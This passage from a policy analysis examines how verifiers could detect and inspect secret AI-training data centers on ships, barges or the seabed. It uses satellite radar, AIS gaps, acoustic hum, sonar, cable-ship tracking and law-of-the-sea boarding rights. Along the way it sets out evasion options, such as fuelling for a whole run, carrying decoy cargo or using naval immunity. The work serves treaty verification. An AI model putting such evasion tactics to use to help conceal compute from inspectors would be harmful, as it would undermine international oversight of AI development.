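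A verifier could also follow old ships that leave trade without going to a scrapyard. Infomarine reports that only 298 ships were recycled in 2025. Equasis' *The 2022 World Merchant Fleet*, a count based on an international ship-safety database, lists 979 ships over 25 years old and of at least 25,000 gross tonnage (GT), which is few enough to check. But the car carrier that Mitsui and Kinetics plan to convert is only about 9,700 GT, and there were 18,755 ships over 25 years old between 500 and 25,000 GT.

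### A dark ship in the open ocean

A large ship far from land is suspicious if it appears on radar with no matching AIS broadcast, especially if it is still in roughly the same place weeks later. But it could be a warship, a tanker evading sanctions, or a ship with a broken transponder. Most fishing boats that don't broadcast are too short to be mistaken for a 120-meter ship.

Legitimate compute at sea would give a compute ship almost no cover. Panthalassa plans to launch several wave-powered compute buoys over the next year, Hindustan Times reports, but they are too small for a large ship to be mistaken for one.

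A supply ship could lead investigators to a dark vessel. If the supply ship keeps broadcasting, its track shows it stopping for hours in an empty patch of ocean. If it switches off its transponder, the length of the gap limits how far it can have gone. At 12 knots, a ship that disappears for ten days can have traveled at most about 2,700 km from port and returned. If the port is on a straight coast, that leaves some 11 million square kilometers to search, which takes about 70 wide radar images instead of the 2,200 needed for the whole ocean.

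The owner can avoid this by loading enough fuel and food for the entire run. The verifier then has to find the ship directly. A sharp optical image might show unusual exhausts and intakes, and a thermal image might show a stationary ship giving off tens of megawatts of heat. Together, these images would justify a closer inspection, but only someone on board could confirm that the ship was running a training cluster.

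### A ship that lies about its purpose

A compute ship could broadcast its true position and pretend to be a car carrier. Its radar position would match its AIS position, so the matching methods described earlier would not flag it. If a 100 MW ship could run its computers while sailing, it could reach 10^26 FLOP during a month at sea without a suspicious stop. Nobody is known to have tried running computers at this scale on a moving ship.

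A compute ship's business would look stranger than its movements. A car carrier that never visits a car terminal has no obvious way to earn money. Its fuel purchases would also be unusually large, because 100 MW of computing needs about 430 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a day, while a car carrier typically burns some tens of tonnes. Ships waiting for work also go without port calls, and drillships and offshore construction vessels also use a lot of power while staying in one place.

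The best evidence would come from those who deal with the ship, such as charterers, fuel suppliers, insurers and foreign ports. A state shipping company could forge its own cargo records, but it would have more trouble inventing a delivery to a foreign port, because the port should have its own record. The owner could reduce the risk of being caught by carrying some real cargo or using only domestic ports.

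### A vessel moored at a port or energy site

In port, a compute vessel would have a heavy power cable or its own generators, discharge warm water, and never load or unload cargo. Powerships, floating gas terminals and accommodation barges share some of these features. Accommodation barges stay in place for months while people come and go. Jalopnik's *Data Center Builder Puts Construction Workers In Barge* describes one in Norway with 220 cabins for workers building a data center on land.

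Mooring a compute ship beside a power station would make its electrical connection look normal. Mousterian, Samsung's partner in Texas, is developing a site partly on land and partly on water, next to a gas-fired plant in Houston, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas Startup Mousterian Inks Deal for Its First U.S. Floating Data Center*. A secret vessel in such a place could draw electricity from the plant before the power reached the public grid.

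Such a vessel might also be missing from lists of ships. The commercial database behind the UK Department for Transport's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026) covers only mechanically propelled vessels, so it would leave out a barge without an engine, such as Seatrium's.

Investigators could compare the power station's output with its deliveries to the grid, or check the port's lease and the barge's electricity meter. A cheating host government could falsify all of this evidence. Only an inspection on board would then reliably show whether a barge held a data center, though a thermal image could help inspectors choose which barge to visit.

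### A naval vessel

Almost everything that would make a commercial compute ship suspicious is normal for a naval ship. Naval ships can legally sail without AIS, carry large generators, refuel at sea and keep outsiders away. The clue would be a change in one ship's behavior, such as a supply ship that stops serving the fleet but keeps its full crew and gives off heat around the clock at its berth.

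Supply, repair and hospital ships seem better suited to hiding compute than aircraft carriers. They have more usable space, and rival navies probably watch them less closely. Outsiders might struggle to distinguish 10 MW of computing from the ship's normal load. A ship under repair or testing its engines could look much the same as one running computers.

Warships are immune from foreign inspection, so outsiders could not board one without the owner's consent. Good satellite coverage could raise a suspicion that a warship carried a data center, but would rarely confirm it or rule it out. To find out, a verifier would need an informant, records showing that chips had gone to the navy, or permission to board.

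### How many innocent ships a filter would leave

A filter can classify most ships correctly and still flag far more ordinary ships than compute ships. Suppose there is one 100 MW compute ship of at least 25,000 GT, and software uses satellite images and AIS tracks to flag ships that stop for weeks, make no cargo calls or give off unusual heat. The software has a 90% chance of flagging the compute ship and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ships. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has published a test of such a filter.

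Equasis counted 20,762 ships of at least 25,000 GT in 2022. The filter would wrongly flag about 208 of them. The chance that any one flagged ship is the right one is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 208) = 0.4%

The next table varies the false-alarm rate and the number of ships searched. The narrowest group has 830 roll-on/roll-off ships (which include car carriers), 504 passenger ships and 441 offshore vessels. These types have large decks, large generators or a reason to stay in one place. The size of the widest group is UNCTAD's estimate for the start of 2026, which comes from a different database.

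| Ships searched | Total | Innocent ships flagged at 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three suitable types, at least 25,000 GT | 1,775 | 89 | 18 | 2 |
| All types, at least 25,000 GT | 20,762 | 1,038 | 208 | 21 |
| All types, above 1,000 GT | 62,000 | 3,100 | 620 | 62 |

Searching only the narrowest group saves much work, but an owner who knew about the filter could evade it by choosing a bulk carrier. The middle group also excludes Mitsui's 9,700 GT ship, which could hold 50 MW, so a verifier worried about ships that size would have to start with something closer to the widest group.

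More checks would shorten the list. If detailed images cleared 95% of the 208 innocent ships and business records cleared 90% of the rest, about one innocent ship would remain. But if each check also had a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the compute ship, the chance of catching it would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%.

This calculation optimistically assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. A drillship would look odd for the same reasons at every stage. If the filter flagged 80% of the 441 large offshore vessels, they alone would produce about 350 false alarms, more than the 208 expected from the whole fleet.

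A ship keeps its identity between searches, so once inspectors have checked a drillship, they can leave it off the list until it spends a long time in a shipyard. The first round would take the most work. Boarding 208 ships would be a far larger operation than European efforts against Russia's shadow fleet in 2026, which led to the seizure of just over a dozen ships.

### Is the open ocean the easiest place to hide?

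The open ocean looks like an attractive place to hide a compute ship because it is large. Suppose a verifier bought 70 wide radar images a week, the number proposed for monitoring high-seas fishing, and spread them evenly over the ocean. In 29 days the images would cover about 13% of it. If the radar detected 90% of the large ships in its images, the verifier would have about a 12% chance of detecting a compute ship during a month-long run.

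Those odds favor the owner, but they worsen with time. If the chances of detection were independent from month to month, the chance of at least one detection would reach 54% after six months. Once radar detects the ship, its missing AIS signal immediately makes it suspicious. Even if nobody finds it at sea, a known ship that vanishes from AIS for a month leaves a gap that investigators can ask about later.

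A vessel in port will appear in almost every satellite image of the harbor. It is safer than the ship at sea only if the chance that someone recognizes it within the month is below 12%. That seems achievable for a state using its own port, because the state controls the port authority, the utility and the police, and daily deliveries and technicians look normal on a quay. A private owner hiding from its own government would lack that protection.

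A state could probably hide a moored commercial vessel or a naval ship for a year more easily than a dark ship at sea. For a single short run, the open ocean might be safer, provided the ship needed no supplies and nobody noticed its conversion.

A state that controls a port also controls the warehouses next to it, which can pipe in seawater for cooling and are easier for technicians to reach than a ship. Teague and colleagues consider a data center easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed, because equipment and staff can arrive without attracting attention. Much of that reasoning applies to ships too. The main reasons to choose a ship are that it can be fitted out elsewhere and leave before inspectors arrive.

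### What a legitimate floating industry would change

Floating data centers are rare enough today that finding one would be remarkable. That could change quickly if developers meet their targets. TechRadar reports that Mousterian wants to deliver more than 1.5 GW, or about 30 units of 50 MW, within about three years. Atomarine advertises 1.5 GW a year, or 15 to 20 of its barges. Samsung is aiming for commercial use by the first half of 2028, according to Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026), though it has no signed order yet.

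If 100 legitimate floating data centers were operating, the filter in the example would flag about 90 of them, raising the number of innocent ships on its list from 208 to 298. Thermal images would not clear those 90, because they would be giving off a data center's heat. Their movements could also become less suspicious, because Mitsui and Hitachi want ships that can relocate as demand changes, Marine Technology News reports.

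The industry would also make a secret ship easier to build. Shipyards would have standard designs and experienced workers, and an order for marine cooling equipment would no longer stand out. Data Center Frontier reports that Mitsui alone operates more than 80 car carriers, so suitable hulls would not be scarce.

A register of floating data centers would remove most of the 90 extra ships from the list. It could record each vessel's berth, power capacity and chips, and require operators to give notice before moving the vessel. Any unregistered floating data center would break the rules, whatever it was computing. Inspectors would still have to check what the registered ones were doing.

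Merchant ships must already register with a flag state, and classification societies review their designs and inspect them in service. ABS (2026) says its work covers floating data centers from concept through operation. A treaty could require these societies to report any data center they approve, although a state building one in secret could bypass the societies.

The register would need to define capacity clearly. Voltgrid News couldn't establish whether the 50 MW quoted for each Samsung unit referred to the computers or the grid supply, though the developer's announcement, carried by Pipeline (2026), gives it as the figure for the computers. The register would also need to cover barges without engines, which some ship databases omit.

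False registration, as in the Midag's case, is a harder problem. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the IMO's Legal Committee is preparing non-mandatory guidance, partly to deal with such fraud. Inspectors could catch a false entry by comparing the register with the flag state's records, but only if the flag state cooperated.

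## Finding seabed data centers by sound, survey and construction traffic

A working capsule on the seabed would not appear in the satellite searches that find ships. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and too little sunlight comes back from 35 meters down to form an image. Radar can reveal shallow sandbanks through their effect on the waves above, but Teague and colleagues doubt that a group of capsules would change the waves enough. Satellites would seldom detect the site's heat except in calm water. A verifier would have to listen for the site, survey the seabed with sonar, or notice the yards, ships and barges that build and service it.

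### Why a seabed site hums

Alternating current magnetizes the steel core of each transformer at the site first one way and then the other, and the steel changes shape slightly each time. The core therefore vibrates twice per cycle, producing a steady hum at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid or 120 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, plus harmonics (tones at multiples of that frequency).

Teague and colleagues focus on this hum because both types of capsule would produce it. Gas-filled capsules also have fans, whose shafts add tones at roughly 20 to 150 Hz and whose blades add tones at about ten times those frequencies. Liquid-filled capsules have no fans, but liquid passes vibration to the sea more easily than gas does, so the team expects the two types to be about equally loud. The estimate assumes that the cable carries alternating current. A site supplied with direct current would need electronic converters, which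 could produce different tones.

### How loud the hum would be

Decibels are logarithmic, so an increase of 10 dB means ten times the power. Underwater levels use a reference pressure of 1 micropascal, while levels in air use 20 micropascals. Sound of the same intensity also has a higher pressure in water than in air. Together these differences add about 61.5 dB to the underwater level, so 137 dB in water is as intense as about 75 dB in air, roughly the level of a vacuum cleaner a meter away.

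There is no known published measurement of transformer hum from a seabed data center, so Teague and colleagues start from an American industry standard for land-based transformers about the size one capsule would need.

| Step | Change | Level after this step |
|---|---|---|
| One transformer in air, adjusted for human hearing | – | 60–61 dB (air) |
| Remove that adjustment, which discounts low tones | +12 to 19 dB | 72–80 dB (air) |
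| Convert to the underwater scale | +61 to 62 dB | 133–142 dB (water) |
| Subtract losses through the hull | −15 to 25 dB | 108–127 dB |
| Add up 75 to 100 capsules | +19 to 20 dB | 127–147 dB |

The final figure is the source level, the loudness 1 meter from an imaginary single source that replaces the whole cluster. Even at 147 dB, a 150 MW site would emit only about four thousandths of a watt of sound. A single offshore wind turbine is louder, at about 156 dB.

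### How far the hum would carry

The hum fades with distance. The study uses a simple rule for shallow water:

received level = source level − 15 × log₁₀(distance in meters)

Sound that spreads freely in all directions loses 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance. Sound trapped between the surface and the seabed would lose only 10 dB if neither absorbed any of it. The study's 15 dB is a compromise between the two, since the seabed absorbs some of the sound.

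At 10 km, the loss is 60 dB, so sound from a 137 dB source arrives at 77 dB. Noise from distant shipping is about 75 to 80 dB in a band 1 Hz wide near 100 Hz. Software can pick a steady tone out of slightly louder noise, so Teague and colleagues set the detection threshold at 75 dB. The table shows the results of their method for the low, middle and high estimates of source level, then with one assumption changed at a time.

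| Assumption | Low estimate | Middle | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 3 km | 14 km | 63 km |
| Background noise 10 dB louder | 0.6 km | 3 km | 14 km |
| Loss of 17 dB per tenfold distance | 1.1 km | 4 km | 17 km |
| Loss of 20 dB per tenfold distance | 0.4 km | 1.3 km | 4 km |
| One capsule instead of 75 to 100 | 0.2 km | 0.7 km | 3 km |

Source level affects detection range the most. The 20 dB between the low and high estimates changes the range about 20-fold, and the study's stated uncertainty of 15 dB either way would change it 100-fold. The loss through the hull is the least certain part of the source level estimate, and its 10 dB spread alone changes the range almost fivefold.

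Teague and colleagues narrow the nominal 3 to 60 km to a working range of 5 to 20 km, because their rule underestimates losses into the seabed over long distances. That justifies lowering the upper limit but not raising the lower one. Their noise figure also comes from a deep-water site, and coasts are usually noisier. A lower limit of 3 km or less would fit their assumptions better.

Very shallow water shortens the detection range further. A 100 Hz tone has a wavelength of 15 meters, and water 9 meters deep over sand can barely carry it. Subsea Cloud's proposed Jules Verne pod would sit at that depth.

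The last row of the table matters because a single 2 MW capsule could reach the draft treaty's ban threshold in three weeks. A line of fixed sensors along 1,000 km of coast would need 25 sensors if each had a range of 20 km, 100 if the range were 5 km, and more than 700 at the 0.7 km estimated for one capsule.

### Why submarine listening networks don't solve the problem

The US Navy's SOSUS network tracks submarines with arrays of hydrophones (underwater microphones) and can detect a source of less than one watt from several hundred kilometers away. It uses a deep layer of the ocean where sound travels most slowly, centered 600 to 1,200 meters down at middle latitudes. Sound that leaves this layer bends back toward it, so it can cross an ocean basin without touching the surface or the seabed.

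Most of the hum from a coastal data center would not reach that layer. In 35 meters of water, the sound would strike the surface and seabed repeatedly and lose energy. Echoes from the seabed would also mask it. A capsule is easier to track than a submarine in that it stays still and runs continuously, but it is far quieter than the one-watt source in the SOSUS example.

A verifier would therefore need sensors near the site, often inside the territorial sea, which can extend 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. A sensor just outside that limit with a range of 5 km could detect only clusters at least 17 km offshore. With a range of 20 km, it could detect a cluster as close as 2 km to shore, if the cluster lay directly between the sensor and the coast. Microsoft's first capsule was about 1 km from land, but on a broad, shallow shelf, water 35 meters deep may be much farther out.

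Navies already have a suitable portable sensor. The AN/SSQ-53 sonobuoy floats for up to eight hours, which is long enough to record a continuous hum, and sends its recordings back by radio. It also measures the direction of a sound, so two buoys can locate the source. An aircraft, ship or submarine could deliver them, but Teague and colleagues expect a state hiding a cluster to watch the approaches. Existing research hydrophones might help, though there may not be one near a particular site.

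The parties could instead agree to host one another's hydrophones. Teague and colleagues think a refusal would look suspicious, but a coastal state with no hidden data centers would still have a good reason to refuse, because the same hydrophones could record its submarines. Refusal would be stronger evidence if the state also rejected alternatives, such as sensors that process recordings on site and report only steady tones.

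### Why a hum doesn't identify a data center

Ships' generators, offshore platforms, pumping stations and wind farms also produce sound near 100 or 120 Hz. To rule these out, an analyst could compare the harmonics, check that the source stays in place and look for a declared installation there, but couldn't do any of this conclusively with a single hydrophone.

A grid's frequency drifts slightly from second to second, and the hum of every transformer on that grid drifts with it. Forensic analysts already use this drift to date audio recordings. A verifier could record the grid's frequency on land and compare it with the hum recorded at sea. A match would rule out ships that generate their own power as the source, but it wouldn't distinguish a data center from a pumping station on the same grid.

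A seabed cluster would be hardest to detect by sound near a wind farm. *Vibroacoustic Underwater Noise from Fixed and Floating Offshore Wind Turbines* (2026) cites measurements of turbines with strong sound near 160 Hz in one case and 198 Hz in another. The tones in the second case shifted with the rotor's speed, which could help distinguish them from a transformer's nearly constant hum. But wind farms also have transformers, so the cluster's faint hum would mix with a similar hum already there.

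### Surveying the seabed

Sonar can image the capsules themselves. A side-scan sonar sends fan-shaped pulses of sound to both sides as it moves forward. Steel objects return strong echoes and leave shadows where the sound can't reach. An autonomous underwater vehicle, such as the REMUS 600, can carry the sonar close to the seabed. It could image even the most widely spaced cluster, about 300 meters across, in a few passes.

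Finding the cluster takes longer. If the vehicle travels at 1.5 meters per second and images a strip 200 meters wide, it covers about 26 square kilometers a day. It would need three days to search everything within 5 km of a hydrophone, but seven weeks for everything within 20 km. Bearings from two sonobuoys would greatly shorten the search.

A sonar image of dozens of identical cylinders joined by cables would be strong evidence of a seabed data center, because few other installations look like that. A single cylinder is more ambiguous, since it could be a tank or oilfield equipment. Sonar can't show what is inside the cylinders, so proof would require raising one or tracing its cable to shore.

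The vehicle would also risk detection. *A Methodology for Characterizing Underwater Radiated Noise from Submerged Electric Vehicles* (2026) describes recordings of an electric vehicle in coastal water at 1.8 and 2.8 meters per second. The vehicle produced tones between about 1 and 100 kHz, and most of the main groups of tones matched its motor-control electronics. The pattern was similar at both speeds, so slowing down would not remove it. The pulses from the vehicle's sonar are also audible, and harbors can use their own sonar to detect intruders. Teague and colleagues conclude that an agreement would need to expressly authorize these surveys.

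### How many yards could build the hulls

Teague and colleagues expect satellites to be most useful while a state is building the site. They note that 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-size submarines, and they assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the capsules. Analysts already use satellite images to follow submarine construction and estimate production rates. They could also look for unexplained output at these yards.

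The assumed number of yards is probably too low. A submarine may have to withstand the pressure hundreds of meters down, but Microsoft's capsule sat at 36 meters, and companies that make industrial tanks or offshore equipment could presumably build a hull for that depth. Subsea Cloud's liquid-filled design needs even less strength. The hulls that Microsoft and Highlander have used are also much smaller than submarines, at 12 to 18 meters long, so workers could build them indoors. Teague and colleagues themselves expect the bottleneck to weaken if factories begin producing capsules in series.

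### How many ships could lay the cable

The study also relies on the world having few cable ships. It puts the total at about 60, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay heavy power cables. The figure of 60 comes from DCD's *The cable ship capacity crunch*, a 2022 article about ships that lay and repair internet cables, but power cables mostly need different ships.

| Fleet | Number | Left out of the count |
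|---|---|---|
| Internet cable ships, 2022 (DCD) | About 60 | Not stated |
| Internet cable ships, 2025 | 62 | Russian ships and shallow-water barges |
| Power cable ships, estimate by Teague and colleagues | 20–30 | Not stated |
| Power cable ships, 2025 | 37 | China |
| Power cable ships, 2030 forecast | 48 | China |

*The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) gives the newer figure for internet cables and adds that few of these ships have worked in other markets. *CLV fleet is evolving to meet the increased demands of offshore wind* (Briaud and McLean, 2025) gives the newer figures for power cables. The power-cable fleet grew from 23 ships in 2020 and is already larger than the study's estimate. The two fleets together therefore have roughly 100 ships.

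Leaving out China is a serious gap for this purpose, because China would be a leading party to the draft treaty, has the only commercial seabed data centers and has more offshore wind power than any other country. Spinergie's *Subsea Cables Installation Forecast*, which also omits China, projects 15 new power-cable ships by 2028, nearly half of them for the Asia-Pacific region.

States can also add cable-laying ships without waiting for new ones to be built. Briaud and McLean report that converting a ship to lay cables within wind farms usually takes less than a year, and that some offshore construction vessels can do the same work. The largest ships that lay the cables carrying power to shore are harder to replace, because their equipment is too complex to install on a converted ship.

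A hidden cluster might not need a large power-cable ship. A cable for 150 MW might plausibly weigh 80 kilograms per meter, in which case 10 km of it would weigh 800 tonnes. The small barges that lay cables at Japan's nearshore wind farms carry about 1,250 tonnes on average. A verifier who watched only the large ships could miss the installation, so barges and construction vessels belong on the watch list too.

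The list would still be short by shipping standards, and outsiders already track part of it. The International Cable Protection Committee publishes the owners, base ports and capacities of cable ships, and a guide announced by SubTel Forum (2026) uses AIS broadcasts to profile the activity of 50 cable ships and support vessels. Commercial contracts may also provide evidence, but a government with its own fleet doesn't need a contractor. France, for example, bought 80% of Alcatel Submarine Networks and its seven cable ships in 2024, according to Baird Maritime's *Cable sector goes full circle*.

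### Lowering and raising the capsules

Once the cable is in place, a crane barge has to lower the capsules. A single barge would need at least 75 calm days for the full cluster. In that time, a pair of radar satellites could take about 12 images. The images might show the barge repeatedly at the same spot, but an analyst would still have to distinguish its work from other offshore construction.

Teague and colleagues also expect vessels to return for repairs throughout the site's life. If the owner raised each capsule once a year and needed one day to lift it and another to put it back, 75 to 100 capsules would require 150 to 200 barge-days a year. That much barge traffic would be hard to disguise at a place with no declared installation.

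But a single month-long run could probably tolerate its hardware failures, so the owner could leave every capsule on the seabed until the run ended. Watching for repeated retrievals is therefore a good way to find a permanent site, but it would probably miss a cluster built for one run.

Repair ships also have innocent reasons to stop at sea. A forecast by Constable and colleagues implies about 210 repairs to internet cables worldwide in 2025, few enough for a verifier to check each one against a known cable if the cable's owner cooperates. Repairs to power cables add to the total. Between 2022 and 2024, cable-laying ships accounted for only 43% of the vessel-days spent repairing the cables that connect wind farms and grids, according to Briaud and McLean. It is therefore normal to see general construction vessels above a damaged cable.

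### Construction that reveals nothing

Watching ships and yards works only if it starts before construction ends. A state could finish its cable and capsules before an agreement took effect, leaving no construction for the verification system to observe. Analysts could still search old satellite images and AIS records for unexplained stops by cable ships or barges, but those records would contain less evidence if the vessels hadn't broadcast their positions or no satellite had taken a sharp image at the right time.

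The other difficulty is that work on a hidden seabed cluster can look commercial. Wind farms also need power cables, crane barges, survey ships and frequent maintenance. Highlander's Shanghai site already draws most of its electricity from an offshore wind farm, so a cable between a wind farm and a seabed data center is no longer unusual. Spinergie expects companies to install 10,000 km of power cable a year around 2030, a thousand times the length in the example above.

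An agreement could require operators to declare the route and capacity of every new power cable in shallow water. Inspectors could then survey a sample of the routes and look for branches or equipment missing from the charts. A state could leave its secret cable off the list, but if the work were noticed, it could no longer claim that the cable was for a wind farm.

### Would a cheating state choose the seabed?

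Teague and colleagues judge the seabed a less likely choice than a mine, an excavated cavern or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Technicians can walk into all three to replace a faulty part. A builder can also pass off excavation as mining or civil engineering. The team accepts that a seabed site may be harder to find once it is running, but thinks the difficulty of hiding marine construction outweighs that advantage.

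Their ranking is convincing for 100,000 H100-equivalents, even though yards and cable ships are less of a constraint than they assume. A state would still have to install dozens of capsules at sea and couldn't repair them in place. The ranking probably holds for small clusters too. A single capsule needs only a day or two of crane work, but a building with 1,000 H100-equivalents is also easy to hide and far easier to maintain.

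This judgment rests on reasoning, and no field trial has tested it. Nobody is known to have published an attempt to find a seabed data center by its sound, or to have tested whether analysts can tell its construction from ordinary offshore work. If China agreed, researchers could place hydrophones at several known distances from Highlander's capsules off Hainan and measure the hull losses and detection ranges that are now estimated.

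The ranking also depends on what verifiers do on land. If inspectors could enter any warehouse or mine at short notice but had no right to survey coastal waters, the seabed would be a more attractive hiding place than it is in the study's comparison.

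## The right to stop, board and inspect

A verifier who finds a suspect ship or capsule still needs the legal right to board or raise it, which depends mostly on where it is and who owns it. Most of the rules come from the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States, which would help lead the draft treaty's coalition, never joined the convention but accepts most of its navigation rules as customary law.

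### Who has authority in each zone

| Location of the site | Who has authority | Can another state inspect without permission? | Main articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port, river or other internal waters | Coastal state | No | 2, 8, 25 |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) | Coastal state, with some protection for passing ships | No | 2, 3, 17–27 |
| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) | Coastal state for structures, flag state for ships | Structures no; ships only on narrow grounds | 56–60, 80 |
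| High seas | Flag state | Only on narrow grounds | 87, 92, 110 |
| Foreign warship or government ship, in any zone | State that operates it | No | 32, 95, 96 |

A commercial barge at a quay has little more legal protection than a building on shore. The coastal state is also sovereign over the territorial sea and its bed, so it could inspect a capsule like the one Microsoft placed a kilometer off California.

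Foreign ships may pass through the territorial sea, but Article 18 of UNCLOS requires their passage to be "continuous and expeditious", so a ship that anchors for a month to train a model doesn't qualify. The case is harder if the ship trains while sailing through. Article 19 removes the right of passage from a ship engaged in any activity with no direct bearing on passage, which could include training. But Article 21 bars coastal states from imposing their own equipment rules on passing ships unless those rules apply generally accepted international standards, and no such standards exist for AI hardware.

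In the exclusive economic zone, Article 60 of the convention gives the coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and over installations with an economic purpose. Article 80 extends this to the continental shelf, which would cover most capsules farther out. Ships in the zone remain under the jurisdiction of their flag state. The convention doesn't define "ship" or "installation", so a floating data center's status could be disputed. A car carrier under way is clearly a ship, and a barge moored for years looks more like an installation. A ship anchored for a month is harder to classify. A foreign government could also argue that its secret cluster has no economic purpose.

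These rules help a coastal state stop a private or foreign owner. But if the state itself hid capsules in its own waters, no other government would have the right to inspect them.

### Boarding on the high seas

On the high seas, only its flag state normally has jurisdiction over a ship (Article 92). A state that suspects the flag state of failing to control the ship may report this to the flag state, which must then investigate (Article 94). *Law of the sea*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, explains that any interference with a ship's navigation needs a basis in the convention, another treaty or customary law.

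Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on reasonable suspicion of one of five things:

- piracy
- slave trading
- unauthorized broadcasting
- having no nationality
- having the same nationality as the warship, despite flying a foreign flag or refusing to show one

Article 110's grounds for boarding a ship don't include training an AI model or switching off AIS. A compute ship with a false flag would be easier to board, but the officers would be there to check its nationality and would have no clear power to seize its servers. If their suspicion proved unfounded and the ship had done nothing to justify it, the ship would be entitled to compensation for any loss.

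Inspectors may board a ship and find weapons but have no legal grounds to seize them. In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded the So San in the Arabian Sea because it flew no flag, and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them, and no law forbade the sale, so the United States let the delivery continue. Inspectors who found 10,000 H100s on a ship would also lack grounds to seize them unless a treaty bound the ship's flag state or owner.

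Warships on the high seas have complete immunity from the jurisdiction of other states. So do ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service, so a state could shield a cluster from inspection by putting it on a research or supply ship. Immunity also applies in foreign ports. In 2012, Ghana detained the Argentine naval training ship ARA Libertad on behalf of creditors, and an international tribunal ordered its release. A government that rented out computing from a research or supply ship would weaken its claim to immunity, but a secret training run would not raise this problem because it has no customers.

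### Do offshore data centers escape regulation?

In 2000, a startup called HavenCo put servers on Sealand, a wartime antiaircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. HavenCo promised to host online casinos, company records and other material beyond the reach of any country's courts, according to *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012). The platform's occupant, the former pirate broadcaster Roy Bates, had declared it a sovereign state. A British court acquitted him of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform was outside British territorial waters.

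Sealand's legal basis was weak. Britain extended its territorial sea from 3 to 12 nautical miles in 1987, which put the platform within British waters. Sealand's supporters claimed that governments had recognized it in practice, for example by stamping its passports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* points out that those governments generally said they had not meant to recognize it.

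Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much. The dot-com crash did more than any government to cut Sealand's network links. When the business faltered, Sealand allegedly nationalized it, and HavenCo had rejected the outside authorities that might have protected it. Sealand also depended on its neighbors. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a British helicopter and a firefighting tug came to help.

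A private compute ship would similarly depend on outsiders for chips, fuel, insurance and rescue, whereas a government ship can get all of these from its own state. HavenCo is therefore good evidence against the viability of private data havens, but it provides little evidence about whether a state could cheat.

In 2023, Del Complex announced a barge with 10,000 H100s, but Vice later established that neither the barge nor the company was real. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* had reported that the barge would be "free from regulatory oversight", and TechRadar had also described it as an American company's project. Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation", sold digital collectibles and clothing, and used images that appeared to be AI-generated. Vice traced it to the artist and software developer Sterling Crispin. Data Center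 Dynamics said only that it might be a kind of satire.

The barge wouldn't have run on solar power as advertised. Its 10,000 H100s would need about 10 MW, which would take about 36 hectares of panels, or about 50 football pitches, at the average output estimated earlier for the Yokohama pier. The legal claim also fails, because a barge with a flag is subject to that state's law, and any navy may board a barge that has no flag. Article 89 also prevents any state from claiming sovereignty over part of the high seas.

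Pirate radio is a more useful precedent than either project. Under Article 109, the flag state, the broadcaster's home state and any state that can receive the signal may prosecute an unauthorized broadcaster at sea, and their warships may board the ship. An AI agreement could give several states similar powers over unlicensed training, so that a private owner couldn't avoid enforcement by registering the ship in a lenient state. The agreement would not bind states that hadn't joined it, and government ships would still be immune.

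### Counting missiles on trucks

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, had to deal with Soviet intercontinental missiles carried on trucks. The United States had at first wanted to ban mobile missiles, partly because they were so hard to count. START allowed them under several rules:

- **Counts:** Each side declared its mobile missiles and launchers, which could carry at most 1,100 warheads in total.
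- **Restricted areas:** Road-mobile launchers had to be based in areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each.
- **Notifications:** Launchers could leave these areas only for listed purposes, and each side had to notify the other of relocations and large dispersals.
- **Unique identifiers:** Each mobile missile had its own number, which inspectors could compare with the declared list.

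American inspectors also watched the gates of the factory at Votkinsk that assembled the missiles. Each side had to open garage roofs and display its launchers on request so that the other could count them by satellite.

Under these rules, inspectors didn't have to follow every launcher, because a launcher in the wrong place or a missile with an unlisted number would have been evidence of a violation. The system operated for 15 years, and both sides met START's 2001 deadline for cutting their nuclear forces.

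AI chips are much harder to control with START's methods than mobile missiles were. Russia had a few hundred road-mobile missiles, all of them large and in military hands. There are millions of AI chips, private companies own most of them, and one person can carry several. START inspectors also couldn't prove that no missiles had been hidden before they arrived at the factory, and chips made before monitoring begins create the same problem.

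### Boarding agreements and challenge inspections

The So San affair helped prompt the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The initiative created no new right to board, so the United States signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states. Three of those states (Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands) account for more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage. Under the Liberian agreement, American officers ask permission to board a suspect ship and may go ahead if Liberia doesn't reply within two hours.

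There is little public evidence of how much these agreements have achieved. In 2011, the US Navy intercepted the M/V Light, which it suspected of carrying missile technology from North Korea to Myanmar. Belize, its flag state and one of the 11, agreed to a boarding, but the crew refused. The navy didn't force its way aboard, and the ship eventually turned back. Turning back was enough to stop a delivery, but a ship carrying a data center could keep training AI models on the way home. China, whose consent would matter most, has not joined the initiative.

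The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site under another member's jurisdiction or control. The accused state can't refuse, and the convention's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

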